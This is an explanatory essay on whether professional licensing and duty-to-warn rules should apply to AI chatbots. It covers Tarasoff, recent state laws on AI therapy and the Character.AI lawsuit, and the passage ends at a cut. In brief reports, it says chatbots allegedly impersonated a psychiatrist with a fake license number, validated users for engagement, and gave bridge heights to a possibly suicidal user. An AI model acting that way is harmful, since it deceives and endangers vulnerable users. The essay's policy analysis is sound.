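# Should scope-of-practice and duty-to-warn obligations apply to AI systems?

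## What licensing law and the duty to warn ask of human professionals

Scope-of-practice rules determine who may do professional work, such as treating an illness or advising on a lawsuit. A duty to warn or protect requires some professionals, mainly therapists, to act when a client seems likely to hurt someone. In the United States, both come mostly from state law, which legislators and judges made with humans in mind. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which aren't sold as professional services, now give much of the same guidance without a license. Lawmakers, courts and scholars disagree about whether either obligation should extend to these systems or to the companies behind them.

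Suppose someone spends an evening with a chatbot. They ask how to come off a benzodiazepine (a kind of sedative), whether they can reopen a lawsuit they settled last year, and where to put their savings. Then they write that they want to hurt their neighbor.

Telling a particular patient how fast to cut a dose generally counts as practicing medicine, which states reserve for license holders. The 2025 *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* helps explain why, because following it takes clinical judgment. Clinicians who follow it usually start with cuts of 5 to 10 percent and typically go no faster than 25 percent every two weeks. Anyone can look up those figures, but clinicians also review the patient's other medicines and conditions beforehand, look for withdrawal symptoms after each cut, and change the pace to suit the patient.

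The question about the lawsuit resembles a real dispute, described in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). The insurer Nippon Life claims that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her attorney a year later about reopening it. He reminded her that she had signed a release, and she allegedly turned to ChatGPT. A human without a law license who advised her would risk a charge of unauthorized practice of law (UPL). *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule that anyone may give general legal information, but only a lawyer authorized in the state may apply the law to someone's specific situation. Illinois, where Nippon Life sued, has one statute from the mid-1800s against practice by unlicensed persons and another from 1917 against corporations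 providing legal services to customers.

The savings question falls under a somewhat different system, in which people who give investment advice for pay generally have to register with a federal or state regulator. Whether the listener must act on the remark about the neighbor depends on the listener's profession. A therapist would have to act in most states. A lawyer in California may break a client's confidence to protect the public but does not have to, according to *No Duty to Warn in California* (Weinstock, Bonnici and colleagues, 2014). A financial adviser would ordinarily have no duty to act.

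### How licensure works

Licensure is a state's rule that only people who have passed its tests and accept its discipline may do certain work. A classic American case on licensure involved an 1882 West Virginia statute that required everyone practicing medicine to hold a certificate from the State Board of Health. Applicants could qualify with a diploma from a reputable medical college, with ten years of continuous practice in the state, or by passing the Board's examination. Anyone who practiced without the certificate faced a fine of $50 to $500, one to twelve months in jail, or both.

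A physician named Dent had been practicing since 1876, which was too short a time to qualify by experience. The Board also rejected his diploma because it did not consider the Cincinnati college that issued it reputable. He kept practicing, a jury found him guilty, and the trial court fined him $50. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889).

A license also limits its holder to a scope of practice, the set of tasks the holder may perform. In most states, for example, a psychologist may treat depression with talk therapy but may not prescribe an antidepressant. Professionals' obligations continue after they are licensed. For lawyers, Escher and colleagues list a character requirement at admission, then duties of competence, loyalty, confidentiality and communication, and rules on handling clients' money. Disciplinary authorities can suspend the license of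 a lawyer who breaks these rules, and the client can sue for malpractice.

A client who takes advice from a nonlawyer gets none of this. The client usually cannot sue for malpractice, because there was no attorney-client relationship. States try to make up for this by acting against nonlawyers, whom courts can jail, fine, or order to stop giving legal advice.

Professionals are licensed mainly because clients cannot tell good ones from bad ones. Justice Field, writing for the Court in Dent's case, observed that everyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill," so patients rely on the license. He also held that the requirements must relate to the occupation and that people must be able to meet them through reasonable study. He expected the requirements to grow as physicians discovered new treatments.

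Another reason is that some harm cannot be put right afterward. Escher and colleagues give the example of a client who misses a deadline in immigration removal proceedings because of bad advice. A later judgment against the adviser will not necessarily bring the client back into the country.

Licensing limits how many people may sell a service, which tends to raise the price, and those who cannot pay go without. Many Americans handle serious legal problems without a lawyer. Escher and colleagues, who favor enforcing the rules, acknowledge that the ban on unauthorized practice restricts competition. They cite research in which complaints came more often from lawyers than from consumers, and in which most enforcement officials reported few cases of serious consumer injury in a given year. These findings weaken the case for the ban as consumer protection, but I don't think they refute it on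 their own, because an effective ban would also leave few people injured, and clients who cannot judge advice may never learn that it hurt them.

### Restricting the work or restricting the title

West Virginia made it an offense to treat patients without a certificate, so Dent would have broken the law even if he had not put the letters M.D. after his name. Under title protection, a state forbids people to call themselves a doctor or therapist without a license but lets anyone do the work. Under such a law, Dent could have kept prescribing as long as he stopped presenting himself as a physician. Lawyers call presenting oneself this way "holding out."

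States now use both approaches for AI. *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, an April 2026 survey by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, reports that Tennessee and Idaho have prohibited chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, a rule that works like title protection. Some other states have banned AI from providing therapy directly, regardless of how it is labeled.

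### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

American common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, does not generally require anyone to control another person's behavior or to warn the people it endangers. Someone who overhears a threat on a bus can keep quiet without owing damages. The exception is for a special relationship, a tie that makes someone legally responsible for preventing harm done by or to another person. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California applied that exception to psychotherapists.

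The court worked from the allegations of the victim's parents, because the trial court had dismissed their case before trial. Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. The officers picked Poddar up, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and the therapy notes, and ordered no further attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded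 her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on October 27 Poddar killed her.

The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other reasonable step. The court allowed the parents to sue Moore and his colleagues over the missing warning for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm, but did not find them liable. A state immunity statute blocked the claim that the therapists should have confined Poddar.

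The therapists had a special relationship with Poddar because they treated him, and that was enough to make them responsible for the safety of his victim, Tarasoff, even though she had never been their patient. The judges drew on older decisions holding doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient. They also quoted two legal scholars, Fleming and Maximov, who argued that a therapist who takes on a patient becomes involved enough to bear some responsibility for anyone the patient is known to threaten. The campus police had also heard about the danger and had briefly held Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff, so they did not owe her a warning. Without a requirement like this, anyone who learned of a threat could be sued for staying silent. The court left open whether a foreseeable danger might ever be enough to create a duty without such a relationship.

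Professional bodies, including the American Psychiatric Association, had argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably and tend to overpredict it. The majority replied that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that it was reasonable to accept some unnecessary warnings in order to save lives. They also rejected the objection that patients would stop speaking freely, holding that confidentiality has to give way where disclosure is essential to avert danger. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore and his colleagues had predicted the killing. He would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it. His objection has some force, and California legislators later narrowed the duty.

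### From "warn" to "protect" in California

People still often call this the duty to warn. Weinstock and colleagues argue that the name has been accurate in California for only two short periods. The court's first Tarasoff ruling, in 1974, imposed a duty to warn, but the court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced that duty with a duty to protect, under which a warning is one option among several.

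In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. It also gave therapists immunity if they made reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. But the statute referred to a duty to "warn and protect," and in 2004 appeals courts read this as requiring a warning. After that, a therapist who gave no warning was liable if the patient carried out the threat, even if the therapist had taken other precautions.

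Weinstock and colleagues describe a hospital patient who said she wanted to kill her father. He was about to leave prison after serving a sentence for killing her mother, and he had recently threatened the patient. Her clinicians thought he was much more likely to kill her than she was to kill him, and feared that a warning would make matters worse. Under the 2004 rulings, they had to warn him or risk liability.

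An amendment effective in 2007 gave therapists back the choice. Another, effective in 2013, removed the word "warn," but it changed only the name of the duty, as the bill text in the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)* (2012) makes explicit. Therapists still have a good reason to warn, because notifying the victim and the police discharges the duty under the current statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They also have less freedom than the word "protect" might suggest, because a separate rule requires licensed psychotherapists to notify local police within 24 hours when a patient makes a serious threat of violence. *Your Duty to Report Serious Threats of Violence*, a guide from the state's association of marriage and family therapists (CAMFT), covers this rule.

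### Where the states stand

There is no general federal duty to warn, and states adopted different rules after Tarasoff. The most recent count, in Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), is 29 states with a mandatory duty, 17 with a permissive rule and four with no recognized duty. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) compares earlier counts by Herbert and colleagues and by Edwards, which gave different totals.

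| Count | Mandatory | Permissive | No duty or no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert and colleagues, 2002 | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Edwards, 2012 | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| Lior, 2026 | 29 | 17 | 4 |

The drop from 33 to 29 doesn't necessarily mean that any state abandoned the duty. Edwards counted a state as mandatory if its courts had indicated that they would follow Tarasoff in a suitable case, as in Alabama and Georgia, while Herbert and colleagues classified those states as having no guidance. Johnson and colleagues classify North Carolina as mandatory, but the insurer Coverys, relying on the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists it as having no duty. The exact figures are therefore only moderately reliable, though all three counts put more states in the mandatory group than in either of the others.

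In a mandatory state, a therapist who does nothing about a qualifying threat can be liable to the victim. In a permissive state, the therapist may disclose the threat without liability for breaking confidence, but the statute does not require it. Johnson and colleagues think silence can still be the riskier choice there, because the statute protects only therapists who disclose. Where a state offers no guidance, a therapist could be sued by the patient for disclosing or by the victim for keeping quiet.

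Even states that make the duty mandatory differ on what triggers it. According to *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, some statutes require imminent danger and others serious danger, and not all require an identifiable victim. States also cover different professions. In Johnson and colleagues' lists, many states include psychologists, social workers and physicians of any specialty, while New Hampshire's entry appears to cover only physicians.

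### Who could bear the obligations

It is clear whom a licensing board would discipline and whom a victim would sue when the therapist is human, but with a chatbot it could be the developer, the deployer or a supervising professional. The developer is the company that builds and trains the AI model, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. The deployer is the company or institution that offers the AI to users, such as a hospital that puts a chatbot on its website for patients. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. A supervising professional is a license holder who uses the AI in practice or signs off on its work, such as a therapist in Illinois who has software transcribe sessions, which MultiState reports that the state allows.

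There are roughly four views on how licensing should apply to AI. Some people would reserve professional work for licensed people, who could use AI but would remain responsible for the advice. Others would let AI systems give advice and forbid only false claims that they are licensed professionals. A third group would leave AI advice outside licensing and deal with harm through general law, such as negligence and product liability. A fourth would have states authorize AI systems to practice if they pass tests and stay under supervision. The duty to warn is a separate question, because a company can learn that a user is dangerous whether or not its chatbot practices a profession. People who agree about licensing may still disagree about whether the company should have to act.

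## The case for keeping professional work with licensed people

Supporters of this view would let AI help professionals but not replace them. The clearest legal examples are recent state statutes on therapy, which professional associations did much to bring about. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped write its state's bill, according to NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*. In California, the state psychological association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists co-sponsored a bill by state senator Steve Padilla. In a statement from his office, Padilla argued that AI can be a tool for professionals but "cannot be the professional itself."

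### Discipline, unspoken signs and loyalty

A licensing board can suspend a careless therapist, but it has no such power over a chatbot, which is unlicensed. Padilla's fact sheet, quoted in the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), notes that AI does not carry a licensed professional's legal or ethical responsibilities. A state can still fine the company, but the therapy statutes mostly fine companies for offering the service at all, not for treating a particular client badly. The argument is about who is accountable when advice is wrong, so it would hold even if chatbots gave excellent advice. But it depends on current law, and legislators could instead put professional duties on the companies.

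Supporters also doubt that software can detect what a client leaves unsaid. Joy Alafia, who directs CAMFT, warned in a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that the technology can miss emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes, or validate clients when they need guidance. The Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* describes a test by Stanford researcher Jared Moore, who gave chatbots a message from someone who had just lost a job and wanted to know which New York bridges were taller than 25 meters. Several chatbots listed bridges, though a therapist would be expected to recognize a possible suicide plan in the question.

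Moore's study dates from April 2025, and newer models may handle the same message better. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that enforces the state's therapy law, also limited his claim to current AI in an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), arguing that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now." Better systems could weaken this part of the case, but they would not weaken the argument about discipline.

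The last argument is about loyalty. A good therapist tells a client when it is time to stop coming, even though the therapist loses income. A company that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason to do the opposite, and Newsday reports that many AI apps are built to keep users engaged and to support whatever they say. Padilla's fact sheet warned against putting commercial interests above Californians' wellbeing. The Nevada social workers described therapy as "a professional relationship, not a product." Therapists who charge by the session have a similar conflict of interest, but they answer to a licensing board if they exploit a client.

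The professions have their own stake in these laws. Supporters of the Illinois law listed "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioral health providers among its aims, in a statement quoted in the National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). Their arguments may still be right, but this stake is a reason to ask for evidence of harm. California's board reported only a few AI complaints over a year, and the three it described all concerned therapists' own use of AI, such as one who pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool. People harmed by a chatbot may not think to complain to a therapists' board, so the low number is weak evidence either way.

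### The Illinois act clause by clause

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, forbids any individual, corporation or entity to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. Because it restricts the work and not just the title, a company cannot comply merely by disclosing that its therapist is software.

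Another clause limits what licensed professionals may hand over to AI. They may not let it:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
- generate recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Human review makes a difference only for recommendations and treatment plans. A therapist who gave clients a chatbot to talk to between sessions would probably break the rule on direct interaction, even if the therapist read every transcript. Software that detected low mood from a client's voice would break the rule on detecting emotions, however accurate it was.

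Therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for what the act calls supplementary support, which includes keeping therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data to track progress, and finding referrals. In both cases, the therapist remains fully responsible for everything the system produces and how it uses data.

The consent rule applies when a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and the session is recorded or transcribed. The therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count as consent, and clients can withdraw consent later. A therapist who types notes from memory and has AI tidy them does not need consent under this clause.

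The act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counselors, music therapists and psychiatric nurses, but it expressly excludes physicians, so the limits on using AI do not apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the main clause would also stop psychiatrists from offering talk therapy at all, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

Treto's department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not define what counts as a single violation, so it is unclear whether a company whose chatbot counseled a thousand people would face one fine or a thousand. The act also does not expressly let an injured client sue. Religious counseling and peer support are exempt, as are public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer" therapy.

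### How the other states differ

Nevada acted slightly earlier. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has applied since July 2025 and carries fines of up to $15,000 per violation. It forbids companies to offer an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Companies also may not claim their AI can provide such care. Therapists, here including psychiatrists, may use AI only for administrative tasks and face discipline from their boards if they go further. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists or social workers.

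Maine's law is the closest to the Illinois act. The governor signed it on April 13, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *LD 2082* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says the law prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Another firm, Orrick, notes that therapists who use AI for support tasks must, as in Illinois, take full responsibility for its outputs.

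The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) has nearly the same ban on companies but gives therapists more freedom to use AI. A chatbot may communicate therapeutically with a client who has an established relationship with a therapist, who oversees how the client uses it. The therapist is responsible for clinical judgment but not for the vendor's design, algorithms or outputs. That is fairer to a therapist who cannot inspect the software, but it leaves no licensed person responsible for a bad output that the therapist could not have foreseen. A state health office can investigate a company that offers AI therapy, but the act states penalties only for breaches of confidentiality.

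Legislators strengthened the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) as it went through. As introduced, the bill mainly barred services that represented AI as providing diagnosis or treatment. The final text forbids corporations and other entities to offer mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. The attorney general and private parties can both sue. Because Vermont counts some unlicensed psychotherapists as mental health professionals, the law reserves the work for human practitioners more than for license holders.

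An earlier draft of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) would have made it unlawful for anyone to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted bill omits that clause. It limits how therapists use AI, and it forbids companies to present AI as a psychotherapist or to suggest that chats have the confidentiality of therapy. A therapist can still bring AI into a session if therapist, client and software all interact in real time.

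| State | What the law forbids | Who is liable | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Any person or company; fines up to $10,000 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada | AI programmed to give mental health care, and claims that AI can give it | AI providers, with fines up to $15,000; therapists, through discipline | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; licensing boards |
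| Maine | Therapy that no licensed professional provides | Any person or company; therapists | Unfair-trade-practice law; licensing boards |
| Rhode Island | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Any person or company, but with no stated fine | Executive Office of Health and Human Services |
| Vermont | Mental health services that no professional provides | Companies and other entities; therapists, through discipline | Attorney general; private lawsuits; licensing boards |
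| Colorado | Presenting AI as a therapist; therapists' unsupervised use of AI | Anyone who makes the claim; therapists | Consumer protection law; licensing boards |

Press counts of the states that "ban" AI therapy differ from these texts and from one another. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) lists the six states above and Tennessee. Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026) counts only Illinois and Nevada as bans, although Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont had acted by then. As worded, five of the seven laws reserve therapy for human professionals, though Nevada's covers only purpose-built systems. Colorado's and Tennessee's laws restrict what companies may claim. Rhode Island's therapy act took effect on June 22, 2026, as Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) explains. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5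 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) instead gives January 2027, when a separate act on companion chatbots takes effect.

### California's veto

Padilla's bill, SB 903, would have added California, the most populous state, to this group. The April 2026 version followed Illinois in requiring a licensed professional to conduct any psychotherapy offered to the public. The version that reached the governor banned therapy from companion chatbots, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*.

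The bill had almost no opposition in the legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records a final Senate vote of 40 to 0 and an Assembly vote of 74 to 1, although Padilla's office gave the Assembly count as 71 to 4. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. California still has a 2025 law against AI systems that pose as licensed health professionals.

California's behavioral sciences board had supported the bill on condition of amendments. In its analysis of the April version, the board could not tell which state board would handle a complaint about a chatbot that gives restricted care without naming its profession. California has separate boards for physicians, psychologists, nurses and several kinds of counselor, and such a chatbot, unlike a human therapist, does not obviously belong to any of these professions. Any similar law could face this problem, but Illinois avoids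 it by giving enforcement to a single department.

### What counts as therapy

Reserving therapy for licensed people requires a definition of therapy, and some products are hard to classify. Earkick is a mental health app with a chatbot that looks like a cartoon panda. Newsday reports that the company at first avoided calling it a therapist, but after users wrote the word in reviews, the company adopted it so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 the company backed away from the term again, changing the description on its website from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care."

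Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said that the app does not diagnose anyone, but the Illinois restriction also covers services to "improve" mental health. The self-help exemption might still protect Earkick if regulators accept that a conversational app counts as self-help material. But the exemption depends on whether the product purports to offer therapy, and a company can change that by rewriting its website. Two apps could hold identical conversations and differ legally because of their descriptions, in which case a restriction on the work starts to operate like title protection.

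The other states would treat the panda differently. Nevada's self-help exemption uses the word "products," which fits an app better, but it protects advertisements and other statements about those products. A company could still break the rule on what it programs the AI to do. Rhode Island dropped "improve" from its definition and covers only services that diagnose or treat. Vermont has no self-help exemption, but its definition requires therapeutic decisions as well as therapeutic conversation, and a chatbot that only listens and encourages might not make any. Colorado expressly allows coaching, journaling and mood monitoring if the tool does not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly discloses that it is not a substitute for clinical care.

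The Illinois law is even harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT after a breakup that they feel worthless, and it responds with sympathy, asks what happened and suggests a way to question the thought. If an Illinois therapist had software do this with a client, it would likely count as forbidden therapeutic communication, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. But that definition covers only clinical or professional settings and governs what therapists may delegate. For a company, the issue is whether it provides or offers a service to improve mental health. OpenAI could argue that it offers a general assistant and that the user chose to confide in it.

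Nevada's wording favors the company even more clearly, since nobody "specifically programmed" a general assistant to be a therapist. It could also discourage developers from training chatbots to respond to distress with proven therapeutic techniques, because a developer that did so might come closer to breaking the law than one that ignored the issue.

Some sponsors expected their bills to do more. Representative Amy Kuhn's measure in Maine would ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" cannot replace live therapists, according to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. The law can stop a company from offering ChatGPT as therapy, but whether it applies when users turn to ChatGPT for comfort on their own is much less clear.

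### How companies and regulators responded

Ash, an app sold as AI therapy, blocked new users in Illinois and urged them to write to their legislators. Earkick changed its wording but stayed available in the state. Stephan called the law "very muddy." Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked whether a website disclaimer would be enough to comply. Treto would not discuss specific examples and told the Daily Herald he would go by "the letter of the law."

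Illinois relies on complaints, which Treto's staff investigate as they do other reports about licensed or unlicensed practice. This approach works less well when users like a chatbot that is bad for them.

Two states have used older laws, rather than new therapy statutes, against AI companies. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, which hosts chatbots with invented personalities, in May 2026 for practicing medicine without a license. Lopopolo reports that one of its characters had told a state investigator it was a psychiatrist and given an invalid license number. Texas opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta in August 2025 under consumer protection law. Both cases involve chatbots that allegedly presented themselves as professionals or mental health tools. Those laws would be harder to use against an app that openly describes itself as software, and the Illinois approach matters most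 for such apps.

### Do bans push people toward worse chatbots?

Critics argue that these laws remove products designed for mental health and leave people with products that were not designed for it. Ash's developer complained to Illinois users of "misguided legislation" that banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The developer has an obvious commercial interest, but the Illinois and Nevada definitions are difficult to apply to ChatGPT, which supports its complaint. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, who sees real dangers in current chatbots, told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop people from using them for emotional support.

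Some critics also worry that bans keep better tools from appearing. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that Nevada could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist whose Dartmouth team ran a randomized trial of a therapy chatbot, objected that Illinois gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe. He also thinks the field should move much more cautiously.

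Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through the social workers' association, replied that a shortage of therapists does not make a chatbot an adequate substitute. He told the Associated Press that "not everybody who's feeling sad needs a therapist," but called offering a bot to people with serious mental illness or suicidal thoughts "such a privileged position." Senator Judy Amabile, a sponsor of the Colorado legislation, described some AI models as "bad actors claiming to offer low-cost care" in the Colorado House Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law* (2026).

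Hillman's reply is persuasive about what seriously ill people deserve, but it does not answer the objection about substitution. If someone in Illinois cannot get a therapist and finds Ash blocked, the law helps them only if what they do next is safer than using Ash. They might call a crisis line, talk to a friend or open ChatGPT. The strength of the objection depends largely on which of these people do, and neither Ash's complaint nor Hillman's reply includes evidence on that.

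Jacobson's concern is easier to address without giving up the principle that professional work should stay with licensed people. Vermont lets companies offer AI mental health services as part of a study that an ethics board has approved. Rhode Island also exempts approved research, as well as AI tools that the federal Food and Drug Administration has cleared. The Illinois act has neither exception.

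## The case for banning false claims to be a professional

People who take a narrower view would let a chatbot discuss symptoms, lawsuits or grief with anyone, as long as it does not make users think that a licensed professional is answering. They object to deception, because patients rely on licenses and someone who falsely claims one exploits that reliance. Explaining how doctors usually treat depression does not exploit it if the speaker claims no credential.

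Oliver Roberts, an adjunct law professor who also runs an AI company, argued for this kind of law in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He would ban chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a license, falsely claiming that a human professional has reviewed an answer, or using protected titles in ways likely to mislead consumers, but he would not restrict the information itself. He expects that companies would switch off anything close to legal help if they were liable for legal information, and that people who represent themselves in court because they cannot afford a lawyer would lose the most.

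A rule about claims is also easier to apply than a definition of therapy. An investigator can ask a chatbot whether it has a license and save the answer, without having to decide whether a sympathetic conversation counted as treatment.

### Title rules in California, Tennessee and Utah

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use words or letters implying that they may practice a health profession. Those rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), so it was unclear whether they applied to software that calls itself a nurse. Governor Newsom signed AB 489 in October 2025 to settle this. Under the text in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), licensing boards can enforce the existing title rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system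 that uses the restricted terms in its "advertising or functionality." The word "functionality" extends the rules beyond the company's website to what a chatbot writes in a conversation.

A separate clause forbids terms suggesting that a licensed human is providing the advice. An app named "AI Doctor" would probably comply, since the name makes clear that no human is involved, but a board could still argue that "doctor" implies a license. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so if a chatbot called itself a nurse in a thousand conversations, the company would face at least a thousand violations. Illinois left open in its therapy law whether each use counts separately.

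Under AB 489, the "appropriate" licensing board enforces the law and can seek an injunction. Finding the right board should be easier than under Padilla's vetoed bill, because a chatbot that claims a title usually names its supposed profession. The law also had support from the professions, as the California Medical Association and the union SEIU California sponsored it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

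Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026, covers only mental health. It bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing to the public that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional." State law already defined that term to include psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers and several other professions. According to LexBlog (2026), each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000 under the state's consumer protection act, and private parties can sue.

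The words "able to act as" cover more than claims to hold a license. A company that advertised its software as able to do a therapist's job could break the law even if every page of its website disclosed that the software was AI. But the law may be weaker on what a chatbot writes in private. According to the Tennessee Department of Health, the bill as introduced banned developing or deploying a system that represents itself as such a professional. The enacted sentence instead concerns what the developer or deployer represents. If a chatbot falsely claimed to have a psychology license in one conversation, its developer could argue that the company itself had made no such claim to the public. California's reference to functionality leaves less room for that defense.

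Senator Page Walley, who sponsored the Tennessee bill, told a committee that the bill would make clear that only humans can act as qualified mental health professionals. The bill is narrower than he described, because a chatbot may still counsel people if nobody presents it as a professional. Senator Bo Watson worried that the law could apply to developers independently and stifle innovation.

Utah's H.B. 452 (2025) requires a mental health chatbot to tell users that it is AI before they first use it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. Without such disclosure, a company could obey a ban on false professional titles by never mentioning credentials while its users assumed that a human counselor was typing. But users who know that a chatbot is AI may still overestimate its qualifications, for example by believing that the state has approved it as a therapist.

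### How New York's bill became narrower

New York legislators began with a much broader proposal. The first Assembly version (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6545A*, 2025) would have stopped chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime under two sections of the state's education law if a human gave it. One section covers practicing a licensed profession without a license, and the other using a professional title. The bill would separately have barred "any medical or psychological advice."

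The Senate's original bill, S7263, extended the rule to legal advice. Users could have sued for actual damages, and for attorneys' fees if the violation was willful, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Telling users that they were talking to software would not have protected a company from liability. The bill's official description concerned chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals, but the bill in effect restricted the work chatbots could do, because an operator could have been liable even if its chatbot truthfully said it was not a lawyer.

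Roberts objected to this mismatch and to the bill's use of a rule written for humans. New York's statute on practicing law applies to natural persons, so a court would have had to decide whether a person who gave the same answer as the software would have broken the law. Roberts called this unworkable, which seems too strong, because Nevada's therapy law uses the same comparison. But a legislature that borrows the human rule also borrows its vagueness about the line between information and advice.

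In *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the New York State Bar Association's AI committee, speaking only for itself, backed the original bill and its restriction on advice. But it objected to covering so many professions at once, including optometry, land surveying and interior design. It wanted legislators to start where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

The sponsors rewrote the bill on May 26, 2026. Under the current text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), an operator "shall not knowingly permit such chatbot to impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" of a covered profession. The ban applies only to impersonation that would break the state's laws on unlicensed practice or titles if a human did it. The covered professions still include engineering and architecture, alongside medicine, nursing, psychology, social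 work and law.

So the bill no longer bans advice itself. A chatbot that drafts a tenant's reply to an eviction notice and says it is software would not be impersonating anyone. But the bill covers a little more than the use of forbidden titles, because it doesn't define "impersonate" and a chatbot could pass itself off as a lawyer without calling itself one, for example by inventing a bar number or mentioning its other clients.

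The word "knowingly" could make the ban hard to enforce. The bill treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practice a profession, but the attorney general might still have to prove that the operator knew about the impersonation, which would be easier after a complaint. Operators would not be liable if users intentionally got around the terms of service or the safeguards. Every operator would have to display a notice that the chatbot is not human, but as before, the notice would not be a defense.

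The rewritten bill would let the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day, and it removes the private right to sue. The bill is not law. The law firm Dechert (2026) reported that the Senate passed it on May 26, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records only an amendment that day and the bill's return to the Rules Committee on June 5. It was still in that committee in early September and will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends this month.

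### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania officials sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, on May 1, 2026, under the state's existing Medical Practice Act. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) gives the state's account, which no court has tested.

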